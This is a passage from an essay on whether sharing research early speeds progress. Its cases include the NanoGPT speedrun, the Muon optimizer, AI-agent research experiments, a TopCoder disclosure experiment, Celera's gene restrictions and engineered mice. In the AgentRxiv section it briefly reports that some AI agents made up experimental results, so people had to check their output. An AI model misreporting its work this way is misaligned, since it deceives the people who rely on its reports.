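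Sharing produces that gain whether it happens early or late. If the improvements are independent and add up, a 12-month delay keeps the field a year behind where it could be but doesn't change how fast it improves. Delay slows improvement only when researchers need one improvement to find the next, or when groups waste experiments on a starting point that others have already improved on. Both surely happen in machine learning, but the case for *early* sharing depends on how often they do.

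Recht's other explanation concerns what counts as an argument. In *Benchmarking Culture*, he reduces a successful machine learning paper to the claim that a certain method can predict one thing from another. Sharing the data and code convinces people because they can run the method themselves, so disputes about successes end quickly. He considers a paper invalid if it claims that something cannot be predicted, since a high school student may change the rules slightly and prove the claim wrong. This gives researchers little reason to write up what failed, so the field keeps a poor record of dead ends.

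In the sentence that Lotfi and colleagues quote, Recht also says the field fixates on goals where hill climbing, or improvement by small steps, is possible, and ignores the rest. Lotfi and colleagues add that a new approach has to beat methods that have had years of tuning, on benchmarks chosen with those methods in mind. Researchers had neural networks for translation by 1997, for example, but statistical methods led the field until the mid-2010s, when computing power, data and training techniques had caught up. Benchmarks eventually confirmed the change, so Lotfi and colleagues do not blame them for preventing it. They object that a good idea may have to survive for years while it scores worse than established methods.

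### What Donoho's commentators dispute

The *Harvard Data Science Review* published Donoho's paper in 2024 with 16 commentaries and a response from him. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *Hopes and Limitations of Reproducible Statistics and Machine Learning*, shares much of Donoho's enthusiasm but notes that open research can still be bad research. Colleagues in computer science have told Gelman that much prominent conference work is impossible to reproduce. He blames the incentives. If a professor has many students who must each present several breakthroughs a year, the laboratory cannot be making enough real progress to support all the claims. One easy response is to tune a method to one problem and omit some details from the paper.

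Donoho has a fair reply to part of this objection. In the regime he describes, a paper claims only that certain code gets a certain score on a certain dataset, and anyone can check. Tuning is also harder to hide when the whole workflow is public. But a true claim of this kind can still be useless outside the benchmark, and rerunning the code will not reveal that. Gelman's experience partly supports Donoho. When he and his colleagues prepare software for strangers, they have to take more care than a paper requires, and the extra users find more ways the method can fail. He would like to learn sooner if an idea is a dead end.

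Gelman also objects that Donoho endorses the view that research without all three practices falls short of "truly empirical science". The practices are recent, so this view would disqualify nearly all earlier science. Gelman is right, but Donoho's argument about speed does not depend on the remark.

Lorena Barba's commentary is titled *The Path to Frictionless Reproducibility Is Still Under Construction*, according to the list in Gelman's blog post *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity*, and the evidence supports her title. Only about half the papers at the main machine learning conferences come with code that others can find and download. The position is worse elsewhere. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites a large analysis in which only 31% of workflows could be reproduced. Gelman gives the best answer, that every reduction in friction helps a bit.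 The calculation above supports this, since each week saved on rebuilding shortens every step that depends on another group. But Donoho cannot credit machine learning's past progress to a frictionless state that the field has only partly reached.

Donoho himself offers an alternate history of the kind named in Peter Rousseeuw's title, *An Alternate History for Machine Learning?* He cites later work showing that a different kind of network, which is easier to explain and needs much less computation, could have matched AlexNet's jump in performance in 2012. He thinks the money and attention might have gone to that network if someone had entered it in the contest. If he is right, one contest result led a whole field to pursue one method for partly accidental reasons. Donoho accepts something close to this when he warns that researchers favour deep learning over older tree-based methods partly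 because its shared code is more polished, even for tables of data that suit trees better. In defence of contests, AlexNet was also an outsider, and a public score let it displace the established methods within a few years.

Juliana Freire asks in her title whether the approach can scale beyond machine learning. Donoho gives some encouraging examples. In a contest for chemists who use nuclear magnetic resonance, entrants tried to reconstruct signals from incomplete measurements. The contest led researchers to adopt methods that greatly shorten data collection. Another contest, on finding subgroups of patients in clinical trials, drew more than a hundred competitors. Researchers in other fields have also taken up the idea, as in *Human brain mapping at the singularity*.

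Both of Donoho's contests used synthetic data, though, so the organizers knew the right answers in advance. Many scientific questions have no known answer to score entries against. A reader of Gelman's blog adds that privacy rules and commercial interests discourage sharing, however useful it would be. This reader lost interest in some online data contests because the organizers had replaced variable names with labels such as "Var1", which removed the context needed to understand the problem. Donoho expects fields that cannot adopt the practices to fall behind, and they may, though not necessarily by choice.

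Sharing data, code and scores does not guarantee progress, even within machine learning. In an exchange that Gelman reprints, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman describes a graph from a talk she attended in 2023. It tracked certified robustness, a measure of how well a model provably withstands small malicious changes to its input, across several standard datasets and a long series of papers. The scores had hardly improved in seven or eight years. Researchers had common data and a common score to beat, so something about the problem itself must have held them back.

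## The NanoGPT speedrun, a public record of shared iterations

The NanoGPT speedrun combines Donoho's three practices of shared data, shared code and a common score. The project has kept every record since 2024, with its code, so outsiders can trace how much each contributor took from earlier work.

### The task and its rules

Contestants try to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in data centres. The clock stops when the model's loss on a fixed sample of web text falls to 3.28. This loss corresponds to the uncertainty of picking the next word or word fragment from about 27 equally likely options (e^3.28 ≈ 27). The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The contest's name comes from NanoGPT, Karpathy's simple program for training such models.

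Keller Jordan, a machine learning researcher, created the contest. According to METR (2026), an organization that tests AI agents, contestants must use the same hardware and target but may change the training recipe. That includes the model's design, its settings, the low-level code, and the optimizer, the method that adjusts the parameters during training.

To claim a record, a contributor opens a pull request (a public proposal to change the project's code) and attaches logs of the training runs. Once the maintainer accepts it, everyone else can start from the new code. This is intermediate disclosure, since contributors publish each change when it works instead of saving up several for a paper.

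Luck is a problem, because the same code gives a slightly different loss each time it runs. Someone who repeated a run often enough would eventually get below 3.28 without having improved anything. The project therefore requires a statistical test over several runs. The company Prime Intellect used a similar test for its own experiments, which it describes in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. Its agents had to run each recipe eight times and get an average loss below 3.27859, a margin that luck alone would beat about once in a thousand tries. If the noise is roughly normal, the margin implies that single runs vary with a standard deviation of about

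(3.28 − 3.27859) / 3.09 × √8 ≈ 0.0013

where 3.09 is the number of standard deviations that chance exceeds once in a thousand tries.

Such tests catch mistakes. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the 78th record. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran the code.

The maintainer also has to judge whether a change is worth keeping. GPT-5.5 saved about half a percent by freezing part of the model once the loss was within 0.001 of the target. When METR asked the maintainer to review the change, he said he would reject it as too brittle, although freezing parts of a model late in training is a reasonable idea in general.

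### Where the speedup came from

Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. In April 2026, METR used an AI model to help classify every record by the origin of its main idea.

| Origin | Example | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or software library | Switching to Flash Attention 3, a faster library for a central part of the model | 6.7× |
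| Adapted from existing work with significant changes | Connections that skip layers, borrowed from a design called U-net | 3.0× |
| Invented in the speedrun | The Muon optimizer | 1.6× |

These speedups multiply to about 32 (6.7 × 3.0 × 1.6), which differs from 31 only through rounding. On a logarithmic scale, imported ideas account for slightly more than half of the progress and invented ones for about a seventh. Most of the speedup depended on papers and libraries that people outside the contest had published, and much of that publishing was ordinary final disclosure.

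Only one of the first 20 records introduced a new technique, Muon, compared with a third of the later ones. The fall in training time from 45 minutes to about three by January 2025 therefore mainly shows how fast volunteers can combine known techniques when they share code.

The later records are a better guide to the pace of new work. According to METR's July update, training time fell 57% between the 19th record, in January 2025, and April 2026, a speedup of 1 / 0.43 ≈ 2.3 in about 15 months, or roughly twofold a year. Two analyses that METR cites, by Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach, estimate that the computation needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year since 2019. Progress in the speedrun looks somewhat faster, but its figure measures training time rather than computation, and the periods overlap.

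METR also estimated that the records took about 1,650 hours of work up to April 2026. It based this total on an AI model's rough estimates from the code, which it scaled up after interviewing two prolific contributors. By these estimates, an invented change took about eight times as much effort per 1% of speedup as an imported one. Reuse would therefore save a lot of work, though the comparison leaves out the effort of whoever had the idea first.

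The interviews suggest otherwise. The two contributors described six records, and the three that drew on outside papers took about as much time relative to their gains as the other three. Neither kind of evidence is strong. For one record, the AI model estimated about 7 hours, while the contributor remembered 40. The findings could both be right if adopting a well-known technique takes little time but making a recent paper's method work in a heavily tuned program takes much more. The three records that drew on papers all came after the techniques that were easy to adopt had already been used.

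Another part of Premise 2 is that sharing lets separate groups pool their effort. The speedrun pooled less effort than its 38 contributors might suggest, since METR found that the top 10 account for 90% of the speedup. But some of the contributors would have had trouble contributing to a closed project. In *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, Larry Dial lists sixteen changes, most of them his own, with links to the pull requests and estimated savings of half a second to four seconds each. At the time he didn't work in AI and had no colleagues who did, and he valued the contest because he could quickly find out whether an idea was any good.

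Outsiders also find mistakes. One AI system, Station, found that the compiled program had been silently ignoring one of its settings. Human contributors had missed this for months, even though they could all read the code.

The contest continued after METR's first count, reaching 82 records and a 33-fold speedup by the end of April 2026. By June, human contributors had cut the training time to 79.7 seconds, and an automated system from the company Recursive then cut it to 77.5 seconds, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results*. A post on Backlist's *@ypwang61* gives 77.34 seconds. Either figure makes training about 35 times as fast as at the start.

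Eighty-two records in just under two years is one every eight or nine days. The journal versions of bioRxiv preprints take about five and a half months to appear. If speedrun entries took that long, each newcomer would start about 19 records behind.

That would slow the contest only if improvements depend on one another, and they often do. In Prime Intellect's experiments, an agent running the model Kimi K3 adopted a new way of scaling updates and then found that two mechanisms behind its previous record had become useless. Claude Opus 5 retested a setting and got a new record from it because the rest of the recipe had changed since the first test. Contributors who tested ideas on code several months old would therefore waste some of their experiments and draw wrong conclusions from others. This is the best evidence in the speedrun that sharing work early has benefits over sharing it later.

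### Muon, from a speedrun entry to trillion-parameter models

The third record, set in 2024, used Muon, an optimizer that has since spread further than any other idea from the contest. An optimizer determines how the model's parameters change after each batch of training text. Language models had usually been trained with AdamW, which scales the change to each parameter based on the size of that parameter's recent gradients.

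Muon instead treats the parameters of a layer as a matrix, a table of numbers that transforms one list of numbers into another. A typical update changes this transformation strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest. Muon makes the change about equally strong in every direction, so the model can also learn from weaker signals.

It first averages recent gradients into a matrix M. Any matrix can be written as M = USVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and S contains the strength of each. Ideally, Muon would set every strength to 1, which leaves UVᵀ. Computing this exactly is slow, so Muon repeats a calculation that needs only matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very fast. Each round changes a strength x as follows:

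x → 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

Suppose two directions start with strengths of 1 and 0.1. After one round they are at 0.70 and 0.34, and after two they are at 1.11 and 0.99, so the tenfold difference is almost gone. More rounds never bring the strengths to exactly 1, but getting close is enough in practice.

Jordan reports in *Muon optimizer* that the method gets more than 30% extra learning from the same data and adds less than 3% to the running time. He recommends it only for the network's internal matrices and uses AdamW for the embedding and the output layer. The performance figures are the developers' own, and independent re-tests of optimizers are a better guide to the size of the gain.

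Jordan never wrote a conventional paper about Muon. He doubts that good-looking results in a paper are strong evidence that an optimizer works, and he trusts speedruns instead. He released the code and a blog post, and anyone could see that the record had been broken.

Some large companies have adopted Muon, and METR notes that two Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, were trained with it. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, found that some parameters grew too large over a long training run, so it added weight decay, a steady pull towards zero. It also rescaled Muon's updates to the size of AdamW's so that teams could switch from AdamW without searching for new settings. Moonshot published these changes, and PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, now offers both Jordan's version and Moonshot's. According to the tutorial *muon optimizer for dummies*, developers have used modified versions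 on models with up to about a trillion parameters, some eight thousand times as many as the speedrun's model.

Other researchers have copied the contest as well as the optimizer. OpenAI has held a related contest called Parameter Golf, and *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (Öztürk, Pfefferle and Hutter, 2026) introduced a speedrun for models that make predictions from tables of data. Adding Muon, mostly with the settings from the NanoGPT contest, produced that speedrun's first record and cut training from 74 minutes to 54 and the number of training datasets from 80,576 to 45,824.

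Muon's history fits premise 2 well. One group released a rough version of the method, a second fixed its weaknesses at a larger scale, and a public library made both versions available to everyone. Nobody outside the closed laboratories can tell whether one of them already had something similar.

### AI agents with and without shared work

An experimenter can control which earlier work an AI agent sees, but can't make human researchers forget what they have read. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the code of one speedrun record and asked them to match the next. Some agents also got a description of the improvement, as pseudocode, plain text or a short paper. The score was the share of the human speedup that an agent recovered. For example, if the record had fallen from 200 to 180 seconds, an agent that reached 190 would score 50%.

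Without a description, none of the agents recovered more than 20% on average. Descriptions helped, but the agents still struggled. These were early 2025 models, far weaker than current ones, and the description contained the answer. The experiment therefore shows how much harder it is to rediscover an improvement than to copy it, but provides little evidence about whether seeing one improvement helps an agent find the next.

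Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, address that question more directly. They built a preprint server for AI agents and connected it to automated "laboratories", groups of agents that read papers, plan an experiment, run it and write a report. The laboratories looked for prompting techniques that would help a small model, GPT-4o mini, solve more of the 500 mathematics problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. Before each new experiment, a laboratory read five earlier reports from the server and five human-written papers from arXiv. In the comparison run, it read only the human-written papers.

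| Set-up | Reports written | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini with no added technique | none | 70.2% |
| One laboratory, no access to earlier agent reports | 40 | 73.8% |
| One laboratory with access | 40 | 78.2% (average of 77.4% in three further runs) |
| Three laboratories sharing one server | 120 | 79.8% (average of 78.7% per laboratory) |

Access to earlier reports made a difference of 4.4 percentage points, or 22 problems. Without it, the laboratory made little progress after about ten reports. But the comparison involved only one laboratory, and all the earlier reports were its own. Removing access therefore took away its memory of its own work, which a human group would keep if it stopped reading other people's preprints.

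The run with three laboratories is a fairer test of sharing between groups, and it shows a much smaller benefit. The three laboratories averaged 78.7%, compared with 77.4% for those that worked alone but could read their own reports, a difference of six or seven problems out of 500. The best result, 79.8%, also came from three times as many attempts, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

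Schmidgall and Moor emphasize that the three laboratories were faster, reaching 76.2% accuracy after seven reports while the single laboratory needed 23. If seven is the count per laboratory, as seems likely, the three had written about 21 reports in total by then, so sharing would have saved time but hardly any work. The whole parallel run cost $280, compared with $92 for the single laboratory. Some agents also made up results, so people had to check the code and output before trusting a reported accuracy.

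Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) reports on two coding agents that spent two weeks on a version of the speedrun that fixes the model and data and counts training steps instead of time. The agents, Codex running GPT-5.5 and Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, made about 10,000 training runs and could read the public entries throughout. Claude Code got down to 2,930 steps and Codex to 2,950, both better than the human record of 2,990.

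They did it mostly by recombining and tuning what human contributors had posted. Claude's best recipe, for example, relied on Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon from a recent pull request. In one phase of the experiment, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and none of the agents' many ideas improved on the baseline.

For these agents, shared work was the main source of progress. That conclusion does not extend to people, who invented a third of the speedrun's later records. In the novelty phase, the agents could still read the public entries but had to propose something different, so the result is better evidence about their originality than about the value of openness.

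The logs also show that public work can easily go unread. Neither agent reliably looked for new pull requests during a run. Claude found Contra-Muon only because it fetched the latest ones after someone had to restart it. Codex tested two variants of Muon about 74 hours apart, though they were nearly the same idea.

In August, Prime Intellect ran a larger experiment with no internet access, using 18 models and 153 runs. The agents started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the human record had by then fallen to 2,600. The best agent, running Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps in just under nine days. It had closed

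(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 / 690 ≈ 82%

of the gap without seeing a single new entry. A strong enough researcher can evidently manage without the latest public results, at least on a problem like this one. Fable 5 had learned from years of published research during its training, however, and Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs. All the winning ingredients resembled ones in the literature.

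Most models did far worse. The second best, Claude Opus 5, closed 54% of the gap. GPT-5.5 got only to 3,234 steps, although it had reached 2,950 in May, when it could draw on the public entries. In May it also had two weeks, Claude's results and some human help, whereas the August run lasted about a day, so the difference may not be due to access alone.

### What is missing from the record

Nobody has run a closed version of the speedrun to compare with the open one. Ten people produced 90% of the speedup, and a company could hire ten people who share everything with each other and publish nothing. That team would miss outsiders like Dial, but it could still use every technique that others had published, and it might be just as fast. The speedrun is good evidence that people improve a program quickly when they can build on each other's latest code, but much weaker evidence that the code has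 to be public.

Most failed attempts never appear in the public record. Both contributors METR interviewed said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, and one recalled about 20 hours of tinkering before a single record showed any promise. Prime Intellect is an exception and released the logs of all of its roughly 10,000 May runs. Even a complete archive would need careful reading, because an idea that fails with one training recipe may work with a later one.

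Finally, the speedrun's model is tiny, and its gains may not carry over to large ones. METR cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the biggest gains in efficiency came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale, such as the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. METR thinks Muon may be one of these, but the speedrun has produced no clear example. Its changes do help a model with 1.5 billion parameters almost as much as the small one. But some exploit quirks of one model size or one target loss, and Jordan himself expects some not to scale. A company training a model a thousand times larger could not expect anything like a 31-fold saving from the same changes, particularly since it would already be using most of the ones the speedrun imported from elsewhere.

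## Experiments and historical cases in which access to others' work changed

The speedrun has no closed version for comparison, but Boudreau and Lakhani ran a contest on another programming problem under different disclosure rules and randomly assigned contestants to them. Their experiment is the most direct test of premise 3, that early sharing leads to more innovation even after allowing for weaker incentives and a narrower search.

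### One problem under three rules

The problem came from Harvard Medical School. Contestants had to write a program that would take 100,000 genetic sequences and work out which gene segments each one came from. Biologists have worked on this kind of problem since the early days of gene sequencing. An automatic test scored every program for accuracy and speed. The problem has no final right answer, so contestants could improve their programs in small steps, much as people do in the speedrun.

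TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests, advertised the challenge to its members, and 733 of them from 69 countries signed up. Boudreau and Lakhani ranked them by skill rating, divided the ranking into consecutive threes, and randomly assigned one person from each three to each group, so the groups were about equally skilled. The contest lasted two weeks, and contestants did not know that other groups had different rules.

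In the final-disclosure group, nobody could see anyone else's code until the contest ended. In the intermediate-disclosure group, every program appeared in a shared list as soon as its author submitted it for scoring, and any member could open the code. A third, mixed group kept its code secret for the first week and shared everything in the second.

Each group had $1,000 a week in prizes. Under final disclosure, the contestants with the five best programs received the whole sum, including $500 for first place. Under intermediate disclosure, the top five received half, and the other half went to the people whose code they had used. Contestants had to list the programs they had drawn on, and crediting others did not reduce their own prize.

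| | Final disclosure | Mixed | Intermediate disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| Active participants | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Submissions per active participant | 6.9 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Solution approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score needed for the top tenth | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

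An active participant is someone who submitted at least one program. Three experts checked which of ten basic techniques each program used, and each distinct combination counted as one approach.

The group that shared its code produced a much better program with less work. Its active members reported working an average of 10.0 hours each, compared with 14.1 under final disclosure. If the 40% who skipped the survey worked about as long as those who answered, the sharing group worked about 330 hours in total (33 × 10.0) and the final-disclosure group about 650 (46 × 14.1).

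Members of the sharing group saved time by reading other people's programs. Thirty of the 33 did so, opening an average of 34 each, and about four-fifths of the reading took place in the first week. Their scores rose together and stayed close to the best score so far. In the final-disclosure group, individual scores went up and down with no common pattern.

Only the stronger contestants gained much from sharing. The top tenth scored 94 or more, twice the cutoff for the top tenth in the group that disclosed its work only at the end, but the median contestant did slightly worse with sharing. The best program matters more to a field than the median one, because everyone can adopt it afterwards.

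### Incentives against reuse

Boudreau and Lakhani had predicted this pattern, which they call a trade-off between incentives and reuse. Early disclosure makes work easier to reuse but makes its author less sure of a reward. A patent or a journal article is a standard unit that others can check, count and cite. Half-finished code is harder to measure and easier to mix with someone else's, so its author has less control over who gets the credit.

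The loss of effort is less certain than it looks in the table. Boudreau and Lakhani call the drop in participation significant, but a gap as large as 46 against 33 would arise by chance about one time in nine, according to a simple test that ignores the matching on skill. The fall in submissions is much clearer, but it probably exaggerates the fall in effort. Some people may have held programs back to keep them from rivals, and others could learn from the shared list what they would otherwise have had to test. Reported hours, which fell by 29%, are a better measure of effort than submissions per person, which fell by 57%.

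A more serious problem is that the prizes differed. The best program earned $500 a week under final disclosure but only $250 under intermediate disclosure, plus any share of the pool for reused code. Some contestants may have given up because the top prize was smaller, whether or not rivals could read their code. A commentary on the legal website Jotwell adds that people in the final-disclosure group had no way to earn credit for helping others, so it is hard to say what caused the difference in effort. According to the same commentary, sharing may also attract weaker programmers, who can copy the leaders near the end.

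An open contest with a fixed sum of prize money has to divide it between those who start a piece of work and those who finish it. This is less true of academic credit, because a researcher whose preprint others build on does not have to give up half the citations. The contest may therefore have reduced effort more than early sharing would among academic researchers.

The experiment also had only one group per rule. Boudreau and Lakhani accepted this lack of repetition so that each group could be large enough to show how a whole population responds to a rule. But if one gifted programmer in the sharing group had happened to find an excellent method in the first few days, everyone else would have copied it, and the group's high scores would be due more to that programmer than to the rule. The mixed group somewhat eases this concern, since it fell between the other two in active participants,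 submissions, approaches and best score. However, its median score was the highest of the three, which neither rule explains.

Boudreau and Lakhani expect the trade-off between effort and reuse to appear elsewhere, but they write that getting better results with less effort "is not a generalizable finding". On a problem where copying helped less, the loss of effort might have outweighed the gain from reuse.

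### A narrower search

The sharing group also tried 30% fewer approaches, 19 compared with 27. Boudreau and Lakhani take this as a sign that people who can see what works will converge on it. There was no sign that contestants used the shared list to find and try new approaches, since contestants in both groups averaged about 0.6 approaches that nobody else in their group used.

The smaller number of approaches in the sharing group is weak evidence of convergence, because that group also made less than a third as many submissions. It tried more approaches per submission, one for every five compared with one for every twelve under final disclosure. Boudreau and Lakhani acknowledge that lower effort may explain part of the difference in the number of approaches.

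A better measure is how often two submissions picked at random used the same approach. This happened about 10% of the time under final disclosure and 15% under intermediate disclosure. Having fewer submissions would raise the figure by chance, but only to about 11%. So the sharing group probably concentrated on fewer ideas, though the difference is smaller than the headline count suggests.

The sharing group also chose good approaches. Boudreau and Lakhani ranked each approach by the best score anyone achieved with it, and every program in the sharing group used one from the top half. This evidence is partly circular, because the sharing group refined its chosen approaches more than the other groups did, which raised the best scores for those approaches. Still, the narrower search did no visible harm here.

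Access to others' work could do harm on another problem. Boudreau and Lakhani give the example of aircraft landing gear. Engineers developed at least four approaches in parallel before they settled on retractable wheels. Small improvements to a fixed wheel, such as a streamlined cover, would never have produced a retractable one, which requires changes to the body of the aircraft. If every designer had built on the best fixed gear of the day, retractable gear might have taken longer to arrive.

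### Seeing scores without seeing code

TopCoder insisted on showing scores and rankings to everyone, including the final-disclosure group. The experiment therefore compares people who saw both scores and code with people who saw only scores. Measuring the effect of the scores themselves would require a group that didn't see them.

Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, studied contests on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make the most accurate predictions from a set of data. Kaggle's public leaderboard shows each team's score but not its methods. In theory, the leaderboard could lower effort, because a team that is far behind may see that it has no chance and quit. It could also raise effort, because a team that cannot see its rivals' scores may wrongly believe its own is good enough and stop too early.

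Lemus and Marshall studied 57 contests with prizes from $1,000 to $500,000. All of the contests had a leaderboard, so they could not compare them directly with contests that lacked one. They built a model in which each team weighs the effort of another submission against its chance of winning, fitted it to the submissions of the top-scoring quarter of teams, and simulated the same contests with the leaderboard hidden. By this estimate, teams made about 21% more submissions with a leaderboard than without one, and the best score was 1.7% higher.

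The extra submissions came from the stronger of these teams. In the real data, total submissions fell by about 2% after a jump in the top score, but teams that finished in the top ten submitted more than before. In about a fifth of the simulated contests, the best score was lower with the leaderboard than without it.

Lemus and Marshall then ran an experiment that did not depend on the model. They divided 220 University of Illinois students into 44 contests of five and randomly gave half the contests a leaderboard. The students had ten days to fill in the missing values of a mathematical function, for a $50 gift card. Contests with a leaderboard received a reported average of about 39 submissions, and those without one about 8. Since roughly as many students took part in both kinds of contest, nearly all the difference in submissions came from how long they kept trying. Best scores averaged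 about 0.22 with a leaderboard and 0.16 without one.

That effect is far larger than 21%, perhaps because the students without a leaderboard received no feedback. If they could not see even their own scores, the experiment measured the effect of having any feedback, whereas the simulation removed only rivals' scores. The students may also have given up sooner than professionals competing for $30,000 because their prize was small and the problem was easy.

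Public scores seem to keep strong teams working, while public code lets people get further with less work and may lead some to put in less effort. The effect of public scores helps explain why performance could rise quickly in DARPA's early contests even when competitors kept their methods secret.

The leaderboard increased the number of submissions most in contests where each submission took a lot of work relative to the prize and strong teams' scores varied widely, as they may when a problem has many possible approaches. Machine learning research often has both features, so public benchmarks probably encourage effort there.

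### Genes that Celera held

Outside contests, nobody randomly assigns scientists to work in secret, so economists look for natural experiments. These are events that researchers do not control and that change access to some work but not to comparable work. The sequencing of the human genome provided one such event.

In 1999, the private company Celera began competing with the public Human Genome Project to sequence the human genome. It published a draft of the genome in 2001 and then stopped sequencing. Anyone could look at Celera's data, and academics could use it in non-commercial research, but they could not pass it on. Companies needed a licence to sell anything based on the data. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced that gene again, and the project had resequenced all of them by 2003.

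Drug companies paid Celera between $5 million and $15 million a year for access to sequences they knew would be free within about two years. Craig Venter, who led Celera, said they "didn't want to wait for it". The price is good evidence that early access was valuable to its users.

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, measured how much Celera's restrictions hindered other people's work. For each of 27,882 genes, she counted later scientific papers about the gene, recorded whether researchers had linked it to a trait or disease, and checked whether a diagnostic test used it. Celera had held 1,682 of the genes, or about 6%.

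Williams first compared Celera's genes with those the public project sequenced in 2001. By 2009, the Celera genes had an average of 1.2 papers each, compared with 2.1 for the others, and 3.0% of them had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4%. But the public project had prioritized genes with known medical value, so Celera's were already less promising. To account for this, Williams adjusted for the number of papers on each gene before 2001 and compared each gene with itself before and after the restrictions ended.

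| Comparison | Papers | Link to a trait or disease | Diagnostic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celera genes against public genes | −40% | −36% | −38% |
| The same, adjusted for earlier papers | −15% | −35% | −23% |
| Each gene before and after the restrictions ended | −45% | −22% | not measured |

The percentages are relative to the average for all genes. Williams summarizes the loss as 20 to 30%, a fair middle value for estimates that range from 15% to 45%. In the last comparison, the restrictions ended when the gene was sequenced a second time, so some of the increase in research may reflect better data rather than easier access.

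She also compared Celera's genes with one another. The public project resequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier papers on a gene did not predict which year it was resequenced. The number of papers on each set rose in the year it became free, and after that both sets attracted similar numbers of papers each year. But the genes resequenced in 2003 continued to have fewer known links to traits and diseases. The data are consistent with an extra year of restriction causing a lasting loss of one year of research.

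The delay left the second set of genes about a year behind but did not slow later work on them. If a whole field shared its work late, its improvement would likewise slow only where each step has to wait for the one before, as in the speedrun.

The restrictions affected even academics, who were officially free to use the data. One scientist told Williams she was unsure whether she could show Celera's data to her own graduate students. To negotiate a licence, companies had to explain their ideas to Celera, which was developing its own products and might copy their ideas.

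Williams cautions that scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have worked on other genes instead, which would make the total loss smaller than her estimates suggest. She also cautions that Celera might never have entered the field if it had been unable to sell its data. The public project had planned to finish in 2005 but moved the date to 2003 after Celera appeared, a change that many observers attribute to the competition.

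A rough calculation shows how much that second point matters. If the first set of genes was restricted for one year and the second for two, and each year of restriction cost a year of research, the total loss was

(1,047 × 1 + 635 × 2) / 27,882 ≈ 0.08 years

or about one month per gene across the whole genome. If competition from Celera made genes available more than a month earlier on average, research as a whole probably gained from its entry, restrictions included. This treats all genes as equally important, which they are not. But it shows that a restriction can do real damage to later work and still be part of an arrangement that speeds up the field.

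### Engineered mice

In the late 1990s, access to two important kinds of genetically altered laboratory mice changed very quickly. Biologists use such mice to study human disease. The chemical company DuPont controlled broad patents on both kinds and demanded licences and a share of the income from later discoveries, even from universities. One kind, the Oncomouse, has an added gene that makes it prone to cancer. The other relies on Cre-lox, a method for switching a gene on or off in a chosen tissue.

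In 1998 and 1999 DuPont signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health and the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier of research mice. The agreements let scientists at non-profit institutions get two kinds of research mouse under a simple licence.

Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, used these agreements to test two opposite predictions about openness. One is that it discourages early-stage research, because the people who do it cannot claim a share of what follows. The other is that it lets more people try more ideas. Aghion describes the study's design and estimates in his lecture slides, *Économie de la science* (2016).

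The team started with 2,171 scientific articles that each introduced a new mouse. Of these, 28 described Cre-lox mice and 102 described Oncomice. The rest described mice that DuPont did not control, so access to those mice stayed the same. The team compared how often other papers cited each article before and after the agreements. A citation is a reasonable sign of use here, since scientists seldom cite such an article unless they are working with the mouse or comparing their results with it.

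| Yearly citations to the original article | Change after access became easier |
|---|---|
| All citations | +30% |
| From senior authors who had not cited it before | +38% |
| From senior authors who had | +14% (may be chance) |
| From papers with new keywords | +26% |
| From papers with only old keywords | −8% (may be chance) |

The increase was 47% for Cre-lox mice and 27% for Oncomice. A larger increase for Cre-lox mice would be expected, because they had been very hard to get before the agreements, while scientists had already been passing Oncomice around informally. The Cre-lox figure is based on only 28 articles.

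The direction of these results is more reliable than their exact size, because the estimates are weaker when the analysis allows for trends that may have started earlier. In that analysis, the immediate increase in all citations falls to about 15%, followed by further growth of about 5% a year, and the difference between new and old authors shrinks.

Murray and colleagues found that openness did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, which is evidence against the fear that people stop making things once others can use them freely. But most of the mice came from academic laboratories, which had gained cheaper access to the tools and depend more on grants and reputation than on licence fees. The study cannot show whether a company would have developed something like Cre-lox if it had expected to give it away.

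Openness widened the search in the mouse study but narrowed it in the programming contest, probably because the contestants were all trying to get a higher score on the same problem, which gave them good reason to copy the leader, while the biologists had different questions. A cancer researcher and a heart researcher who get the same kind of mouse will do different experiments with it, and neither gains much by copying the other.

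### Reports on Cornish steam engines

The Cornish case is much older and more like a machine learning leaderboard. Mines in Cornwall, in south-west England, used steam engines to pump out water. James Watt patented a far more efficient engine in 1769, and the patent lasted until 1800. According to P2P Foundation's *Collective Invention of Steam Engines*, the mine owners resented his refusal to license it cheaply. Once the patent expired, engineers could legally modify the design, and few took out patents of their own.

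In 1811 *Lean's Engine Reporter* began publishing the performance of the steam engines that pumped water from Cornish mines. Engineers judged an engine by its duty, the amount of water-lifting work it did per bushel of coal. The reports let engineers compare engines by this measure and study the best ones.

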